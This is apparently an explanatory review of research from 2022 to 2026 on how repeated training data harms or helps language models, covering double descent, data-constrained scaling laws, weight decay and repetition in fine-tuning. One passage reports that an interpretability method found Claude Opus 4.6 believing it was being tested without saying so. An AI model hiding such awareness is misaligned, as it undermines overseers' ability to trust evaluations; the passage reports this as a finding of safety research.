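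With a small training set, the model stored individual examples, spaced evenly around a circle. With a large one, it stored five general features arranged in a pentagon and mostly left out the rest. At sizes in between, the arrangement was messy and test loss peaked, so double descent was visible in how the model arranged what it stored. Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, reproduced the pattern, but his models switched from examples to features at different dataset sizes, which neither he nor the original researchers could explain.

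Jermyn also tried repeating one example in a set of 30,000. Repeating it two or three times made no real difference, but when it appeared five times, the model stored it alongside four general features and dropped the fifth. Hernandez and colleagues had guessed at this competition for capacity, and Jermyn's experiment showed it directly. But the toy model has no attention heads and processes no text, and Henighan's team said it did not know whether the account would carry over to real models.

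The toy model's central assumption is now in dispute as well. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition, and that most neurons in real networks can be understood as they are. If he is right, the toy model may still show how memorizing displaces a feature under extreme compression, but it is a poorer guide to what happens in a language model.

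### What became of the bridge to scaling laws

Hernandez and colleagues called their result a "bridge" between small mechanisms inside a network and large trends in its loss. They knew of only one other such bridge, the link between the formation of induction heads and a sudden improvement early in training. They hoped that more such links would explain scaling trends and help developers diagnose faulty models. The obvious next step was to count the parameters that held memorized text and watch them compete with induction heads.

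Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from that kind of work. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year it had turned toward research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and the company needs to find out why some of them have misbehaved. Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

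The hope of better diagnosis has outlasted the 2022 paper's plan to trace a rise in loss to particular heads. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A description of this kind can reveal a problem without identifying the heads behind it.

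## How later studies tested and revised the result, 2023 to 2026

In the repeated-data paper, Hernandez and colleagues had warned that as few as two epochs might harm the largest models. A year later, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* seemed to contradict this. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models on limited amounts of text and found that training for up to four epochs was nearly as good as training on the same amount of new text. Their largest model, with 8.7 billion parameters, had a loss only 0.5% higher after four epochs on 44 billion tokens than after one epoch on 178 billion.

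Muennighoff's team repeated the whole corpus evenly, while Hernandez's team repeated a small sample many times among new text. In an even four-epoch run, three quarters of the training tokens are repeats, but each passage is repeated only three times, and the corpus is probably far too large for the model to memorize. The measured results are compatible. For a model with 8.7 billion parameters, the 2022 formula gives a harmful range that starts at about 11 epochs, so four would be safe. Only the extrapolation to models the size of GPT-3 is hard to reconcile with the four-epoch rule, and neither team trained a model that large.

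Muennighoff's team also found that repetition has diminishing returns. They treated repeated text as a smaller amount of new text,

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R / R*))

where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of extra epochs and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Three extra epochs are worth about 2.7 epochs of new text, 15 are worth about 9.5, and no number of them is worth more than 15. In this formula repetition can become useless but never harmful, even though loss rose partway through some of the team's own runs, such as those with 44 epochs.

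### The closest re-run

In June 2026 Chudnovsky and colleagues repeated the 2022 experiment with modern training budgets. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on filtered educational web pages, and repeats again made up 10% of the training tokens. Hernandez's team had trained every model on 100 billion tokens (the introduction to the 2026 paper wrongly says 300 billion). Chudnovsky's team gave each model 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla rule of thumb, and also tried budgets from a quarter of that to four times as much. They repeated whole documents up to 20,000 times and scattered the copies at random through the run.

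Loss again peaked at an intermediate number of repeats, where it was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than without repetition, with a median of 3.1%. The peaks were often broad, and in some series the loss fell only slightly from its peak at very high repeat counts. The team trained each combination of settings just once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance. Their evidence for the peak is that the same shape appeared across 25 combinations of model size and training length.

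### How a 3% rise in loss wastes a third of the computation

To express a 3% rise in loss in terms of computation, the team calculated how much computation a run without repetition would need to reach the same loss. The compute-equivalent loss is the share of the actual computation that such a run would save. At the worst number of repeats, it was 0.19 for the smallest model and 0.33 for the largest, so a third of the computation used to train the largest model was wasted.

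The conversion uses a scaling law fitted to the six runs without repetition,

L = 2.365 + 6.647 × 10^5 / C^0.317

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. For the 344-million-parameter model this gives a loss of about 2.93 nats. No amount of computation can remove the first 2.365 nats, so all of the training beyond that point has gone into reducing the remaining 0.56. Repetition raised the total by slightly under 0.1 nats, which is about 3% of the whole loss but roughly 14% of the part that computation can affect. That part also shrinks slowly. With an exponent of 0.317, getting rid of the extra loss takes about half as much computation again.

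The same arithmetic shows why the waste grew with model size. A compute-equivalent loss of 0.19 in the smallest model corresponds to a rise in loss of about 3.5%, which is larger than the rise in the 344-million-parameter model. Repetition still wasted more compute in the larger model because that model was closer to the lowest loss it could reach, where each further improvement takes more compute.

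The exact figure of a third depends on that floor, which the team estimated from only six runs. A 1% change in the distance between a model's loss and the floor changes the estimated computation by about 3%. Chudnovsky's team consider the peak well supported but treat the percentages as point estimates.

Hernandez's team had measured damage as a reduction in effective model size, and their 800-million-parameter model lost at least half of its effective size. The new measure is more useful for budgeting because a lab can reduce both the model's size and the amount of text to reach a given loss with as little compute as possible. The drop from a half to a third doesn't show that repetition has become less harmful, because the two figures come from different measures and from models of different sizes.

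### Where the peak lies in larger models

Chudnovsky's team fitted a power law to the most damaging number of repeats,

R = 2.31 × 10^10 × N^−0.96

where N is the number of parameters. The table compares it with the harmful range from the 2022 formula. The 2026 figures for the two smaller models are the team's estimates from its runs, and the other two come from the formula.

| Parameters | Harmful range, 2022 | Most damaging repeats, 2026 |
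|---|---|---|
| 34 million | about 250 to 8,700 | about 1,400 |
| 344 million | about 70 to 2,750 | about 155 |
| 800 million | about 43 to 1,800 | about 66 |
| 175 billion | about 2 to 122 | about 0.4 |

At 800 million parameters, the 2026 formula gives about 66 repeats, reasonably close to the roughly 100 that Hernandez's team observed, given that the two teams used different text, model designs and training lengths. But the 2026 line is steeper, and at GPT-3's size it gives less than one repeat, which is meaningless. Chudnovsky's team say the law isn't an exact prediction for very large models, and they read it as a sign that the capacity to memorize grows faster than computation. Their own fit doesn't quite support that, because the size of the most damaging sample grows as computation to the power 0.93, which is slightly slower than computation, though much faster than the amount of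 training text.

The steepness may come partly from how the team counted parameters. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary, and in very small models these lists make up most of the parameters. Only 4.9 million of the smallest model's 34 million parameters lie outside the embeddings and the matching output layer, compared with 169 million of the largest model's 344 million. Counting only those parameters gives an exponent of about −0.62 between the smallest and largest models, much closer to the 2022 values of −0.50 and −0.56. Extending the line through these two models to 175 billion parameters, GPT-3's size, gives about two repeats, the number in the 2022 warning. Two points are too few for a good forecast, but the result shows that the disagreement at that size could be largely due to how parameters are counted.

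Hernandez's team had expected the harmful range to shift if they trained large models on compute-optimal budgets. Chudnovsky's team varied training length from 5 to 80 tokens per parameter and saw no strong effect on where the peak fell, but they tested that full range only on models with up to 93 million parameters.

This result is hard to reconcile with the 2022 explanation, in which the worst damage comes when the repeated sample takes up much of the model's capacity. Repeated data always made up a tenth of the run, so at the same number of repeats, a run 16 times as long had a sample 16 times as large. If a fixed capacity for memorizing determined where the damage peaked, the peak in the longer run should have come at about 16 times as many repeats, where the sample would be the same size as in the shorter run. Even with broad peaks, a shift that large would have been hard to miss. Memorizing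 may still cause the damage, but sample size can't be the only factor.

### The same peak without a transformer

Chudnovsky's team also produced the peak in linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of input features to a target. In their version, a set of features determines the target exactly, but the model is given only some of them. The effect of the hidden features then acts as noise, and with limited data the model can fit chance patterns in that noise as if they were real effects of the features it has.

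New examples help because each has its own hidden part, and the resulting errors tend to cancel out. Exact copies share the same hidden part, so their errors add up. The expected error on new examples is

h × [1 + tr(M⁻¹ (C_u + r² C_d) M⁻¹)], with M = C_u + r C_d

Here h measures how strongly the hidden features affect the target, r is the number of copies, and C_u and C_d are matrices that summarize the visible features of the unique and repeated examples. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the r copies were r independent examples, the r² would be r, so the extra factor of r accounts for all of the harm from duplication.

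If repeats fill a fixed share of the training set, a large sample repeated a few times does little harm because no single example counts for much. A tiny sample repeated very often distorts the fit in only a few directions, and the unique examples determine the rest. The error is largest between these extremes, where the repeated examples carry a lot of weight and are numerous enough to distort much of the fit. In simulations, the most harmful repeated sample was larger for learners with access to more features, as it was for larger language models.

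This regression has no attention heads, layers or tokens, so none of them is necessary for a peak. Like the double descent in the one-layer models of 2022, this weakens the case for damaged induction heads as the cause. The regression can't be used to predict how large the damage should be in a language model or which abilities should suffer most. Because the learner finds the best fit in one step, the regression also doesn't explain why test loss can rise and fall again during a single training run.

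### What a repeated token is worth

Other researchers went back to repeating the whole corpus, as Muennighoff's team had, and looked for a formula that allows repetition to do harm. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest form the penalty is

P × R × N / U

where R is again the number of extra epochs, N the number of parameters, U the number of distinct tokens and P a fitted constant. Repeated text still counts as training, but each extra epoch also adds to the loss, and it adds more when the model is large for the amount of text. For a model with 250 million parameters trained for eight epochs on 200 million tokens, a more detailed version of the formula puts the penalty at about 0.135 nats. The simple version explained 95% of the variation in loss among the team's multi-epoch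 runs, compared with 58% for Muennighoff's formula.

The new formula also changes the advice for labs that have more computation than text. Muennighoff's team had recommended adding epochs slightly faster than parameters, but Lovelace and colleagues found that beyond a certain compute budget, a lab should train a larger model for fewer epochs. They compared the two formulas' recommendations using 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed amount of computation. Their choice of 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs gave a perplexity of 17.7, lower than the 19.3 from the 950 million parameters and seven epochs recommended by Muennighoff's formula. Lovelace's team traced the older advice to constants that Muennighoff's team had taken from DeepMind's runs. When they refitted those constants to Muennighoff's own single-epoch runs, the older formula also favored larger models.

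Hernandez's team had not tested whether weight decay reduces the damage from repeated data. Lovelace's team found that raising it to ten times the standard strength cut the penalty constant by about 70%. This also made single-epoch training worse, so it helps overall only when a lab repeats its text many times. Chudnovsky's team used a tenth of the standard strength, and stronger weight decay might well have reduced their peaks. None of these teams tried stronger weight decay on a small sample repeated hundreds of times, and Lovelace's formula, fitted to at most 16 epochs, does not describe double descent.

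Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, explained why earlier studies had seemed to disagree about model size. They compared each repeated run with two others, one that saw the same text once and one that used the same computation on new text. The extra loss relative to new text depended almost entirely on one quantity,

z = (R − 1) × N / U

where R is now the total number of epochs. It is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of distinct tokens per parameter, the same combination as in Lovelace's penalty. Four epochs at the Chinchilla budget give a z of 0.6 and an extra loss of about 0.01 bits per byte of text, which agrees with Muennighoff's result.

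When a larger model trains on the same text, the best number of epochs is lower. With a billion distinct tokens, it fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. When the amount of distinct web text grew with the model, it stayed close to four. A lab training a larger model on its existing text should therefore cut the number of epochs, but a lab that also collects more text may not need to.

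For the 2022 experiment, z has to be calculated on the repeated sample alone. In the worst case, where an 800-million-parameter model sees 100 million tokens 100 times, z is about 790, over a thousand times Muennighoff's value, which fits the difference in damage. But if the same model sees 10 million tokens 1,000 times, z rises to about 80,000, although Hernandez's team found less damage there. z therefore tracks the damage only up to its peak. Chai and Xiong fitted their formula for partly repeated data to at most 32 repeats, and they refer readers to the 2022 and 2026 studies of the peak for higher repeat counts.

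They also measured how quickly repeated text loses its value, and found that model size hardly affected the rate. A token seen for the second time was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. The average value of the repeats fell to half that of new text after about five epochs at the Chinchilla budget, and after about ten at 300 tokens per parameter.

*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) had already suggested on theoretical grounds that the four-epoch rule couldn't hold for every dataset. It proved for certain kinds of linear regression that each early epoch is worth nearly a full epoch of new data, and that the number of such epochs grows with the size of the dataset, logarithmically in one case and as a power of the size in another. Yan and colleagues then trained a 300-million-parameter language model for 100 epochs on 200 million to 2 billion distinct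 tokens. Larger datasets could be repeated more, but ten times as much text allowed only an epoch or two more. Because they used a single model size, more text also meant more tokens per parameter, so their language-model result may be the same effect that Chai and Xiong measured.

### When repetition helps

Together these studies suggest that repetition does little harm when each passage appears only a few times and the model has plenty of distinct text for its size. It does considerable harm when a model sees a modest sample tens or hundreds of times. The distribution of repeats also matters. Chai and Xiong compared two training sets with equal numbers of distinct tokens and repeats, and the loss was slightly higher when the repeats were concentrated in fewer passages.

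In Chai and Xiong's runs, heavy repetition did more harm when the training text was computer code, which is more predictable than prose. After 16 epochs, a small model trained on code was 0.16 bits per byte worse than at its best, while one trained on books had not got worse.

The spacing between repeats matters in extreme cases. Showing a model the same chunk of text many times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with returning to it once per epoch, while shuffling the order within each epoch changed the loss by less than 0.01. In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that a repeat is worth as much as new text once the model has forgotten the first exposure. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on 800 million tokens of good mathematical text, mixed with varying amounts of web text. Its score on math problems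 peaked after about 30 epochs when each pass included a little web text, and after about 175 when each pass included as much web text as mathematics.

These results, which Zuo and colleagues call preliminary, show that a small model can keep benefiting from good text far beyond four epochs. They are weaker evidence for spacing, because the extra web text also made the training more varied. Chudnovsky's runs suggest that spacing has a limited effect once copies are scattered. In the longer runs, copies of a document were up to 16 times farther apart at the same number of repeats, yet the peak hardly moved.

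The clearest case for heavy repetition comes from fine-tuning. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models that had already learned from large amounts of text on long worked solutions to problems. For the same number of training steps, a 7-billion-parameter model that saw 400 solutions 128 times scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on mathematics and science tests than one that saw 51,200 solutions once. The gains leveled off at about the time the model had memorized its examples. Its loss on unseen solutions kept rising, which would have counted as damage in the 2022 experiment.

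Part of the gain came from the model learning to finish its answers. It completed 24% of them within the length limit after one epoch on the large set, and about 89% after 32 epochs on a small set. Training on solutions with wrong final answers also worked about as well as training on correct ones. This suggests that the model was mostly learning to carry a long argument through to an answer, using knowledge it already had. Heavy repetition may work well for teaching a habit like that but badly for teaching a model to predict text in general.

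Even here, more repetition wasn't always better. A 4-billion-parameter model peaked at an average score of 29% after eight epochs and fell to 12% after 128. Kopiczko and colleagues leave open why full memorization should coincide with better reasoning.
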